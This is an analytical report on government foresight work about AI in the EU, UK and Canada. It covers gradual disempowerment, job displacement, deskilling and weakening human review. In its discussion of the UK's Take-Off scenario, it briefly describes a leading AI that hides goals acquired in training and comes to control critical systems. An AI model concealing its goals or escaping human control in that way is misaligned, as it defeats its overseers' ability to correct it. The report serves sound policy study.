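1. Participants used picture postcards to prompt ideas about topics that receive too little attention. They reduced these to nine topics in five themes, and one group took each theme.
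2. Each group drew a "futures wheel", with a change in the centre, its direct effects around it, and the effects of those effects further out.
3. The groups considered how several effects might combine, then described the resulting world on the cover of an imaginary popular science magazine.
4. They compared the present, the imagined future and the transition between them, and asked what Europe would have to do along the way.
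5. In open discussions, they chose their own subjects and finished by setting priorities.

The futures wheel suits gradual change because it makes people ask what happens next. For example, a group might start with AI that summarises new papers. Researchers would then read fewer originals, and after some years fewer of them would notice when a summary was wrong. The two-axis grid has no step for working out such a sequence.

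Participants applied this kind of reasoning to researchers' skills. They expected scientists to split into two camps, because AI often cannot explain its results. One camp would look for the explanations themselves, and the other would adopt any result that worked when tested. The second camp might produce a boom in discoveries, after which scientists in today's sense would disappear. In one of the participants' stories, "Adopters" rely on AI so heavily that their own thinking suffers and others can easily feed them false information. Some try to save face with "AI detoxes", and the "Purists" look down on them. The story gives the loss of skill consequences, which most of the larger exercises did not do.

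The participants judged AI itself less well. They thought it unlikely to come up with genuinely new ideas, such as new mathematical theorems, by 2035, which already looks too cautious. According to Agenda Digitale's *Intelligenza artificiale, la via per la sovranità secondo l'AI Office* (2026), experts convened by the Commission's AI Office had reported by July 2026 that the best models matched or surpassed human specialists in many tasks in reasoning, programming and scientific research. The story about the Adopters does not depend on the participants' mistake, since researchers would have more reason to rely on better AI.

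SAPEA reports that participants saw AI research concentrating in a few digital companies, and expected that most research institutes would be unable to compete with a few very large ones. Companies that keep their methods closed can manipulate results without outsiders noticing, and can tie data to their own formats so that laboratories cannot easily move it. To counter this, participants proposed certified public datasets, a European computing centre and a shared institute for researchers from all disciplines. Some also wanted Europe to create large technology companies. This would make researchers less dependent on foreign companies, but might not reduce their dependence on companies overall.

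SAPEA stresses that it summarised a discussion and did not review evidence. Two days of storytelling cannot show how likely any of this is. But the participants knew the profession they were writing about, and could say which habits researchers might give up and why. No ESPAS publication gives a similar account of clerks, teachers or judges.

### The missing scenarios for general-purpose AI

No EU institution appears to have published scenarios devoted to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. The Commission's research centre produced scenarios in 2023, but they concern the EU's standing in the world in 2040. ESPAS cites five scenarios on the future of advanced AI by the Centre for Future Generations, an independent think tank.

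The AI Office's expert forum came closest to the subject. It brought together more than 100 developers, researchers, investors and think-tank staff in April 2026, and the office published the results on 15 July. Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) explains that the document collects experts' recommendations and is not the Commission's official position. The experts thought AI might equal or surpass people at every cognitive task within a decade or sooner. They also noticed that the scope for outside oversight is slowly shrinking, because leading companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, which leaves governments and the public with an incomplete picture of what AI can already do.

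Some months earlier, independent researchers had argued that Europe was not ready for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, reviews about 300 sources and concludes that such AI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It finds that European governments do not follow developments well enough, that Europe's position in the industry is weak, and that its policies are not robust enough. Europe hosts about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, for instance, and its AI companies trail the leaders by six to twelve months.

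Negele and colleagues quote Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, who said in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". They want her to commission a report on preparedness, similar to the one on competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wrote for the Commission in 2024, but they do not offer a detailed plan.

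Their case rests on a selective review of the literature, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about both the timing and the consequences. It largely concerns power between states, and the main danger it describes is that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline. Europe could avoid that choice, and its citizens could still lose influence to European AI. One of the three questions they propose for the preparedness report could cover this, since it asks how Europe can prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change. However, a society that prepared only for rapid change could overlook gradual change.

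## The UK Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025

In July 2025 the UK Government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 long-term problems whose harm builds up slowly, from antimicrobial resistance to AI. The analysis grew out of emergency planning, and GO-Science and the Cabinet Office wrote it mainly for people who prepare organisations for floods, cyberattacks and epidemics.

### Why chronic risks have a separate document

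The National Risk Register is Britain's main public list of dangers and the published version of a classified assessment. It covers acute risks, which are discrete events that require an emergency response. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks, because such threats change faster. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, which scores 4, and the maximum impact score of 5.

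A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that erodes the economy, national security or people's way of life over many years. Climate change, for example, is already under way, so rating its likelihood within five years as 100 percent doesn't help planners, and much of its damage will come later. In *About the National Risk Register*, the introduction to the 2023 edition, the UK Government explained that it had left out chronic risks to make the register more useful to emergency planners, and that these risks needed their own process. The Chronic Risks Analysis followed in 2025.

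AI first appeared in the register in 2023, with implications "spanning chronic and acute", according to Tech Monitor, but the government has since classed it as a chronic risk. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered the challenges of AI, and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss of control. The analysis's entry on AI does not include a loss-of-control scenario.

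According to the UK Government's guide, departments must use the analysis whenever they update the register, to show how chronic risks contribute to acute events and make them worse. This gives the analysis a regular place in official work, but it favours slow changes that end in an emergency. Antimicrobial resistance will come up every time because it makes outbreaks more dangerous, but a gradual loss of income or influence may not come up if it never causes an emergency.

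### How officials chose and assessed the risks

Officials chose the 26 risks by consulting government departments and outside experts. The document contains no selection criteria or list of rejected candidates. The risks fall into seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. One risk, end-to-end encryption, is listed without an entry because its analysis was still under review, so the document assesses only 25.

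The team reviewed research on each risk and asked academics and other departments to challenge the findings. For the sections about the future, it drew on existing government scenarios and held workshops where none existed. It then mapped which risks affect which others. Every entry covers current evidence, examples of who is vulnerable, government measures, short-term trajectories and longer-term uncertainties, and includes a diagram of links to other risks. The government measures listed are examples and may not represent current policy.

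The analysis does not rank the risks or score them for likelihood or impact. The UK Government argues that chronic risks are too systemic and enduring for the usual probabilistic method. That is a good reason to leave out probabilities, but officials could still have estimated how severe each risk might become by 2035, or chosen a few figures to track. The entries contain some candidates, such as the share of employers that had trained staff in the previous year, which was 65 or 66 percent between 2011 and 2017 and 60 percent in the latest survey cited. Pat McFadden, then the responsible minister, promised a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament. Unless officials choose such measures, its readers will struggle to tell whether a risk has grown.

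The analysis also assigns responsibility less clearly than the register does. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that a lead department owns each risk in the register. The analysis names no lead department in its entries on AI, technology companies and digital platforms.

### AI, technology companies and digital platforms

The AI entry focuses on frontier models. It attributes their progress to better machine learning, more computing power and large datasets, which let a few big companies dominate the market. It says the computing power used in training doubles every three to four months, which would mean 8-fold to 16-fold growth each year, much faster than the OECD's working paper reports. The source the entry cites dates from 2023.

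Most of the projected effects are forms of misuse, including fraud, cyberattacks and convincing disinformation. Four of the seven links in the entry's diagram lead to crime or attacks. But one passage goes further into gradual change than anything in GO-Science's 2023 scenarios. As businesses automate mental work, fewer people may have jobs, and the state may collect less income tax. The same entry also lists higher tax revenue among the benefits of using AI safely. Both could happen if taxes on company profits made up for lost taxes on wages. The government would then depend on different taxpayers, but the entry, like the 2024 ESPAS report, treats the tax base only as a matter of revenue.

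The entry also warns that disinformation made with AI could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people whose jobs are affected. Its longer-term uncertainties include the extent of job displacement and an international AI arms race. The measures it lists are the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; a health service laboratory for AI; and a research programme on AI and security. None of them deals with employment or tax, although officials call it "crucial" to monitor AI's influence on employment.

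The entry on technology companies contains a better explanation of why a slow change continues. Large companies benefit from network effects, which Global Trends also described, but they also link their products together, so a customer who wants to drop one product has to replace several. In 2023 two companies controlled 70 to 90 percent of the British cloud computing market. Officials expect less innovation, less consumer choice, possibly higher prices, and more damage from each data breach.

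The Chronic Risks Analysis says that, in the longer term, dominant companies could threaten to leave the country unless governments offer low taxes and light regulation, "potentially weakening governmental control". It also considers the opposite outcome, in which public distrust leads to stricter rules and creates opportunities for ethical start-ups. It links the risk from dominant companies to disinformation, AI, biological data collected by wearable devices, and the loss of transatlantic cables, which a small number of companies own and operate.

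Two of the measures could reduce this dominance directly. A 2024 law gives the competition regulator new powers over the most powerful digital firms, and the regulator was investigating cloud services. The remaining measure, an industrial strategy, aims to produce Britain's first trillion-dollar technology business by 2035. The British government might find such a company easier to regulate, but its customers would depend on it just as much.

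People rely more on digital platforms because they have become cheap and convenient. Smartphone prices fell by a third between 2017 and 2022, and by 2020, 92 percent of British adults used the internet. Officials link heavy use of social media to depression, anxiety and isolation, and warn that a disruption could spread to power grids and traffic systems. People who are not online, including the 46 percent of over-75s who did not use the internet, may lose access to services altogether. In the longer term, the internet might split into regional networks, and uneven adoption could widen social divisions and leave more people isolated.

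The entry's headline figure for online sales is 26.6 percent of retail sales worldwide in 2022, but the text beneath it gives the same number for Britain in May of that year.

The diagram for platforms links them to fraud, organised crime, cyberattacks, AI and the power of technology companies. The measures include laws on data protection, online safety and competition, and programmes that teach digital skills and help people get online. Those programmes help people who would otherwise be shut out, but they also make more people reliant on platforms. The entry does not mention keeping telephone lines and staffed offices open, which would be an obvious complement.

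### How the five dynamics fare

The Chronic Risks Analysis describes a full mechanism for only one of the five dynamics, concentration of power. It discusses loss of paid work most specifically in the entry on skills shortages. The entry's list of short-term trajectories says that accountants, programmers and analysts "could gradually be replaced by AI", but also suggests that AI may assist accountants rather than replace them. Officials expect workers to retrain, perhaps as "AI Prompt Engineers", but offer no evidence that there would be enough of these jobs.

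The UK Chronic Risks Analysis says little about delegation. It notes that biased systems may lead to unfair decisions, but it does not describe a manager or civil servant who gradually stops checking a system's decisions. It covers isolation in an entry on platforms, and shared information in an entry on disinformation. It hardly considers skills lost through disuse, since its skills entry is about employers who cannot find qualified staff. The AI entry even lists deskilling as a possible advantage, because it could open some jobs to more people. That may be true, but employers can also replace people in such jobs more easily.

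The clearest passage on the state's accountability is about a government that gives way to companies when they threaten to relocate. Officials did not ask whether such a government would also listen less to its citizens.

### From a few suppliers to weaker bargaining power

The analysis covers most of the steps of a process in which reliance on a few AI suppliers leads to lost skills and then to weaker bargaining power.

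| Step | What the analysis contains | Does it join this step to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms rely on digital platforms | Their use produces data for training AI and may give technology companies more monopoly power | Yes, in the diagram for platforms |
| A few companies supply the leading AI | They own most frontier tools, and their wealth pays for further development | No. The skills entry says AI may replace workers but does not consider who supplies it |
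| Organisations lose skilled staff | AI replaces some workers, and technology companies attract the best of the others with higher pay | No. The entry treats this as a recruitment and training problem |
| Customers cannot leave their supplier | Linked products and the difficulty of switching tie them to one company | No. The entry considers market power but not the customer's lost skills |
| The government loses leverage | Companies threaten to relocate | This is the last step |

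The most important missing connection is between staff skills and the ability to switch suppliers. Suppose the hypothetical county council now relies on one company's software to settle benefit claims, and the company doubles its price. If the council still had experienced clerks, it could threaten to cancel the contract and process claims by hand for a year. Without them, the company would know that the council couldn't carry out the threat. Better competition law would help only if another supplier could take over before the claims piled up.

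Officials mapped links between pairs of risks, and some pairs reinforce each other. For example, AI makes technology companies more powerful, and those companies fund more AI. But mapping risks in pairs cannot show how a loss in one area removes a defence in another.

The map shows the dominance of technology companies affecting 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affecting it. Officials conclude from this that tackling other risks is unlikely to reduce that dominance much. But the number of links does not measure their strength, and a risk with two strong causes might respond well to action on either. The entries on AI and platforms describe how each adds to the companies' power.

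The UK Government suggests that harm to vulnerable people may be the final stage of a cascade, because in its map many risks lead to this harm and few follow directly from it. Under the disempowerment hypothesis, by contrast, losing wages causes further harm by weakening people's influence over institutions.

The Chronic Risks Analysis leaves readers to work out longer chains of consequences. It advises organisations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. A group then chooses the most challenging scenario and uses a futures wheel to trace its consequences, with rings covering two to three years, three to five years and five to twenty years. This exercise could easily reveal the council's problem. In the government's own example, which combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, criminals use ransomware designed by AI, and firms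 remain vulnerable because they cannot hire enough defenders. The slow change matters in this example because it makes an acute event more likely.

### Canada's ranking of 35 disruptions

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, did rate the 35 possible disruptions it covers. Staff drew these from research, interviews and workshops, then asked people to rate each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and to choose how many years away it was, from one to ten or more.

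The centre invited about 2,000 members of its own expert network and received 491 replies, according to a written government answer on openparliament.ca. Of these, 258 came from people in the federal government. About three-quarters of those invited did not respond, so the ranking reflects the views of the members who chose to reply.

"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth for likelihood and impact combined, and respondents expected it in six years on average. It describes AI spreading so fast that society cannot keep up and few people understand where others are using it. It ranked tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact, but still came sixth overall because several disruptions that ranked above it on one scale did poorly on the other. World war, for example, ranked first for impact but missed the combined top ten. "Billionaires run the world" ranked fifth overall,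 and "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first. Respondents expected the latter, which is partly a consequence of AI-generated content, in three years.

Unlike the British analysis, the ranking helps a minister decide what to read first. Its dates are less precise than they look, though. The survey asked people to imagine that a circumstance "reaches a critical point and becomes the new normal", or that a significant event happens. This wording allows for gradual change, but two people could agree entirely about how AI will spread and still choose different years for the point at which society can no longer keep up.

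The survey's evidence on connections is weaker. For each of seven disruptions chosen in advance, respondents had to name two others that it would make more likely, so the survey would have found links even if respondents thought them slight. Policy Horizons Canada cautions that the links do not imply cause and effect, but concludes that six disruptions, including the one about AI, could create feedback loops and a "perfect storm". The British diagrams at least include a sentence on how each link works.

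None of the 35 disruptions is about AI replacing workers. The closest is "Downward social mobility is the norm", ranked eighth, which the centre attributes to unaffordable housing and insecure work. Because respondents had no item on job automation to rate, its low profile in the results is weak evidence of how much it worried them.

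## The UK's revised AI scenarios of June 2026

Britain's second set of AI scenarios, which GO-Science published on 15 June 2026, has a separate axis for job automation, a subject Canada's survey left out. The first set had finally appeared less than fourteen months earlier. GO-Science worked with the science department and the AI Security Institute (AISI), and thirteen government departments and bodies contributed to the workshops. Outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek, and Francesca Rossi and Hamish Hobbs, who had both worked on the OECD's AI futures. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hoped departments would use the scenarios as a "shared baseline".

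### What changed from the first set

In the first set of scenarios, job losses were part of the axis for how much people use AI. After comments from peer reviewers, GO-Science made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty. Job losses don't necessarily match how much people use AI. One law firm might give every employee an AI assistant and dismiss nobody, while another uses AI only to check documents and dismisses the whole team that used to check them. The change seems easy to miss, since Global Government Forum listed only the five old uncertainties.

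The other changes to the framework are smaller. "Safety" became "security", and limits on computing power and data moved to the capability axis. GO-Science also rewrote the evidence behind each uncertainty. It says it used the same method as in 2023, but it describes only a review of the uncertainties, the axes and the evidence. Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and GO-Science doesn't explain how it narrowed these to five futures. Four of the five are revisions of old ones, so the team probably didn't start again from the full list.

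Each axis still runs from 1 to 5, and the scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than today's, and even a 1 for adoption means widespread use. A high score can be bad, since a 5 for displacement means the most job losses.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
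| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the narratives, and a few differ elsewhere in the report. In the text descriptions of the charts, security in Slow Burn is around 5 and cooperation in Augmented Growth is around 4. In an annex, Slow Burn has a 2 for distribution. One description calls Slow Burn "weak" on displacement, although a low score there means fewer job losses. The differences don't affect the narratives, but officials who put the scores in a spreadsheet should take them from the headings.

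In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, AI share prices also fall and the public is wary of the technology. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, so AI becomes cheap for both businesses and criminals.

In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Augmented Growth describes an economic boom in which most people keep their jobs, while Transformation Economy describes mass layoffs, with two American companies supplying the leading systems. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task from 2029, and the leading system hides goals it accidentally acquired in training.

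Augmented Growth is the only entirely new scenario. In 2023 the team had decided not to include a largely favourable future, and GO-Science added this one to give a more balanced picture. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes moved to Take-Off. Transformation Economy revises AI Disrupts the Workforce. GO-Science raised its adoption from 3 to 5 because mass job losses would require a great many firms to use AI.

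### Delegation, work, skills and companionship in the five futures

In Slow Burn, the law, public opinion and safety worries limit what AI may do. Office workers manage several AI agents at once and check on them periodically. GO-Science describes office work in Open Frontier in almost the same words, although firms there often give AI much more access and autonomy. In Augmented Growth, people direct teams of agents, review their output and set strategy. In Transformation Economy, agents carry out whole projects, and people only give final approval to major decisions. In Take-Off, people still formally give that approval, but they almost always accept recommendations that they struggle to understand.

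The military passages show how oversight can weaken while the rules stay the same. Soldiers remain in the loop in Open Frontier, but choosing a target often takes seconds instead of hours, which leaves an officer little chance to disagree.

Job losses begin with employers hiring fewer people. In Slow Burn, they mostly cut junior posts or stop filling them, especially in software, customer service and accountancy. In Open Frontier, firms in technology, finance and professional services also lay off some middle managers. Most people who lose their jobs find others, but often for much less money. In Augmented Growth, unemployment stays stable and workers in exposed jobs get pay rises, though some less skilled work becomes harder and less rewarding. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new work. Unemployment is higher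 still in Take-Off.

GO-Science's clearest passage on lost skills is in Augmented Growth, its most favourable future. Many workers there see their cognitive skills atrophy, depend entirely on AI to do their jobs and struggle when it fails. The same workers are supposed to review what the agents produce. Reviewers who could no longer do the work themselves would miss more errors, so the main safeguard would get weaker each year even though formal roles stayed the same. GO-Science mentions concern about high-stakes industries but does not connect the loss of skills to weaker review.

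Skills disappear differently in the Transformation Economy scenario. Firms still want experienced experts but hardly recruit beginners, so shortages develop over most of a career as the experts retire. A firm that hires no trainees in 2029 will have no experts from that year's intake in 2039, and raising pay cannot quickly produce people with ten years' experience.

AI companionship was only a wildcard in 2023, but is now part of the narratives with the lowest and highest capability scores, Slow Burn and Take-Off respectively. In Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI for friendship, therapy and romance, and become less resilient and less motivated to form human relationships. In Take-Off, people talk to AI for hours a day, and some campaign for its rights. The evidence annex suggests that people who spend much of their time with systems designed to please them may lose tolerance, empathy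 and the ability to resolve conflicts, but that companions might help isolated people, such as the elderly.

Of the four narratives, only Slow Burn mentions companions, but GO-Science says that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them. Their inclusion in Slow Burn suggests that this change needs little further technical progress. Adoption scores only 1 in that scenario, so private life can change a great deal even when the adoption score is low.

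### Same capability, different effects on jobs

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful scenarios to compare. GO-Science gave both a 3 for capability and described AI's abilities in nearly identical paragraphs. In both, agents can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. Security is also high in both, at 5 and 4, but displacement is 2 in one and 4 in the other.

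In the Augmented Growth scenario, social expectations, the law and practical limits keep people in the loop. One practical limit is that power grids and data centres cannot meet the demand for computing power, so organisations have to choose where to use AI. Most firms use it to produce more instead of cutting staff. Their employees earn and spend more, which creates work in hospitality and construction. About half of businesses have adopted AI by 2030. In 2026, around a quarter of British firms used it, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did.

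In Transformation Economy, better algorithms and more energy and computing power have made AI much cheaper to run. Using AI costs substantially less than paying the employee it replaces. Start-ups built around AI take customers from slower firms, which then accept legal risks they used to avoid. The law may be much the same as in Augmented Growth, but competition has made firms less cautious about it.

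Price therefore seems to explain much of the difference. If so, workers in Augmented Growth are secure partly because chips and electricity are scarce, which may not last. Building data centres faster, as ESPAS wanted for Europe, would help end the shortage. GO-Science concedes in its outlook to 2040 that the reasons for keeping people in the loop may stop applying to more and more occupations.

The comparison cannot show how much each cause matters, because the two futures also differ in how many companies lead the market and how well countries cooperate. A cleaner test would change only the price of computing power. The scenarios are also supposed to leave out new action by the British government, but in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards. Officials who want to know what Britain could achieve by acting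 may find that this scenario already includes some of that action.

### From lost jobs to weak demand and falling tax revenue

GO-Science set out the economic assumptions behind each future in words. The table condenses them.

| Scenario | How firms adopt AI | Economic growth | Consumer demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | As slowly as electricity in the early 20th century; a small share of firms | Modest gain | Broadly stable |
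| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century; a sizeable minority | Considerable gain | Under pressure in exposed sectors, while pay and jobs grow in some others |
| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s; about half | Boom | Stable, because most workers' real wages rise |
| Transformation Economy | At unprecedented speed; most firms | Reduced | Falls with wages and employment |
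| Take-Off | At unprecedented speed; most firms | Rapid | Wealthy buyers and investment keep it up |

In the Transformation Economy scenario, firms become much more productive but the country gains little. Firms replace staff, who then spend less because they are unemployed or in worse jobs. This weaker spending cancels nearly all the growth that GO-Science would otherwise expect from such advanced AI. Firms also pay American companies for AI and European ones for cloud computing, so part of the gain leaves Britain. The government collects less income tax and has to spend more on welfare.

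Suppose an insurer in Leeds uses AI to replace 100 claims handlers who earn £30,000 each, or £3 million in total. Fifty of them find new jobs at £24,000, so the group now earns £1.2 million, £1.8 million less than before. The insurer pays an American company £1 million a year for the AI and saves the other £2 million.

What happens next depends on where that £2 million goes. If the insurer's owners spend or invest it in Britain, or competition forces the insurer to cut its premiums, total demand may not fall. The government could also tax the extra profit and recover some of the lost income tax. But if there are only two suppliers of AI this good, the American company could raise its price to £2.5 million. Most of the saving would then go abroad, where it wouldn't be spent in British shops and probably wouldn't be subject to most British taxes.

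Job losses do not always lead to weak demand in these scenarios. Take-Off has more job losses, but growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom because asset owners buy luxury goods and investors build AI infrastructure in Britain. GO-Science did not publish figures showing when spending by the rich makes up for the lost spending of everyone else. It acknowledges that the effect of automation on growth is uncertain, and says that a government unit on the future of work and a planned AI economics institute are studying this further.

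Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, is more optimistic about growth. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, its scenario of extreme change has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. The figures are for the United States, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, and in a milder scenario knowledge workers' pay stays roughly flat although AI does about half of their work. The British and American scenarios are more compatible than they look, because the profits that leave Britain in the UK's Transformation Economy scenario mostly go to American companies. Neither set is a forecast, and Anthropic sells the technology that its scenarios describe.

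### Why safer systems might displace more workers

In the first set of scenarios, the AI systems that put people out of work had the top score for safety. GO-Science now gives a reason why safety and job losses might rise together. A firm that doesn't trust an AI system limits what it can do and pays people to watch it. As the system becomes more secure, the firm gives it more access and autonomy and needs fewer supervisors, so more people lose their jobs.

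The invented county council could go through this in a few years. If its software wrongly rejected one claim in twenty, the council would need clerks to check every decision. If an upgrade cut errors to one in 2,000, the council could check a small sample and keep only two of its twenty clerks. Nobody would have behaved recklessly, and claimants would get better decisions on average. But a claimant who got a wrong decision would find fewer people able to correct it.

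The scenario scores do not follow this pattern. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equal capability, but the less secure of the two has more displacement. The same is true of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Take-Off has the lowest security and the most job losses, because an arms race leads governments and companies to hand control to a system they have reason to distrust.

This suggests that people may delegate just as much under competitive pressure as they would out of trust. It doesn't refute the argument, since other factors also change between the scenarios, and five stories written by one team are not data. Readers also can't use the scenarios to isolate the effect of better security on employment.

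The evidence for the link is also indirect. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools. It found that earlier finance interfaces mostly let AI read and analyse data, while new ones increasingly let it act, for example by transferring assets. This shows that autonomy is growing, but not that better security caused the growth. GO-Science also cites research in which 90 percent of people preferred advice they thought came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. People may therefore take some time to trust better systems.

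In 2023, the 32 members of the public put safety first but also feared mass unemployment. If the link is real, safer systems would reduce the danger of accidents but also make it easier to replace people. A government would still have reason to make AI safe, since unsafe systems might end in something like Take-Off, but it would need a separate policy on jobs and on who has the final say.

### How people lose influence to systems that work

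Two passages about Transformation Economy come closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in the 2023 scenarios. In the first, people retain final approval of strategy but "override AI less and less", which gradually erodes their influence over decisions. They could still overrule the system, but its advice is presumably good most of the time, and a manager who rejects it has to justify the decision and take the blame if it goes wrong.

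The second passage is in the outlook to 2040. "Even if systems remain secure," GO-Science writes, "humans will likely become increasingly disempowered" as they delegate more key decisions to AI. The words "will likely" are unusually firm for a report that assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios. They are in effect a forecast of what would happen if the world reached Transformation Economy. The passage on overreliance in the government's 2023 paper ended in a failure that nobody could contain, whereas here humans lose power without any failure, which is also the most distinctive point of the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues.

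The evidence annex lists three ways in which people could lose control of AI: they could gradually outsource their decisions to it, misaligned systems could cause harm, or systems that run critical infrastructure could malfunction. All three come under security. Yet the Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 out of 5 for security even though people in it are losing control by gradually outsourcing their decisions. The top of the scale describes systems that act as intended and remain within human control, and a system that people could overrule but don't may seem to meet that description.

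The scenarios mostly show this process inside companies. GO-Science expects that large-scale automation may require a new social contract, since under the present one people contribute labour in exchange for resources. It does not explain how people without work would receive resources, or how they would put pressure on whoever provided them. AI has transformed public services in two of the scenarios, but no narrative follows officials who stop overruling it.

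The government in Transformation Economy is also short of money because wages have fallen. It still depends on workers, so it resembles the weak state in the American reports more than the self-sufficient one that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Citizens might lose the leverage this dependence gives them if the government later found enough revenue elsewhere, but the outlook to 2040 does not extend that far.

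People resist in these scenarios, as Jedlička would expect. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests, populist parties campaign against AI, and AI is the decisive political issue. The protests achieve nothing because the scenarios exclude new British policy by design, so their failure is not evidence that resistance would fail in reality, where an election fought over AI would probably lead to some new laws.

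In Take-Off, delegation instead leads to an acute danger. People who approve nearly everything give the leading AI more freedom to pursue its hidden goals, and by 2030 it controls critical systems. As in the earlier Knife Edge scenario, the slow change matters mainly because it removes a defence against sudden catastrophe.

### Five outlooks that point the same way

Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, which GO-Science considers much more uncertain than the rest.

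- In Slow Burn, AI may leave a modest economic legacy, like that of computers and telecoms in the 1990s. If firms overcome the obstacles to adoption, growth and job losses could both increase. A sudden breakthrough could catch institutions unprepared.
- In Open Frontier, job losses are likely to grow through the 2030s, although other sectors expand and the total effect on employment is unclear. Owners of capital gain, and office workers with mid-level skills lose.
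- In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the decade, or about 2.9 percent a year. AI may stop complementing workers and start replacing them.
- In Transformation Economy, displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction for much lower pay. Unemployment may stabilise, but a small group of owners and experts lives beside a majority in insecure jobs.
- In Take-Off, a country's prosperity depends on the computing power and capital it owns, and no longer on the ingenuity or effort of its people. In the worst case, AI threatens human survival.

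In all five scenarios, more displacement after 2030 is either possible or likely. Some of the scenarios, which look like alternatives in 2030, could be stages of the same change over a longer period. Slow Burn could lead to Augmented Growth once firms trust the technology, and Augmented Growth could lead to Transformation Economy once the shortage of computing power ends. GO-Science says that the world could move from one scenario into another. A department that tested a policy against each scenario separately might still miss such a shift, because a retraining scheme that works in Augmented Growth may prepare people for jobs that disappear a few years later.

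### Is AI improving faster than the report assumes?

The evidence annex uses the same METR figure as the OECD's working paper: the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. That figure was already out of date by June 2026. In January, METR (2026) still calculated a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period since 2019, which includes several slower years. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and only 89 days for those released since 2024.

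A month before the scenarios came out, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated from METR's data that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. For its own tests of hacking skills, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's estimates use tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, while METR's use a 50 percent success rate, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar.

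AISI helped to produce the scenarios, so it is odd that they still use the older number. That number also conflicts with the report's introduction, where the length grows from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings in 23 months, or roughly one every three months.

The difference matters most for the two slow futures, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In both, progress slows only after 2028, and AI completes technical tasks that would take an expert days. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2028, or roughly two months of full-time work. If it doubled every four months, it would reach more than two years of work. On this measure, progress would have to slow sooner than the narratives suggest, even at the older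 seven-month rate.

The measure may be a poor guide to ordinary jobs, however. GO-Science warns that the measure covers structured tasks with answers that a computer can check, and says that it did not simply extrapolate from any one benchmark. METR adds that its human testers know less about the project than an established employee would, and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses the data. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the time horizons themselves changed much more, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure on it.

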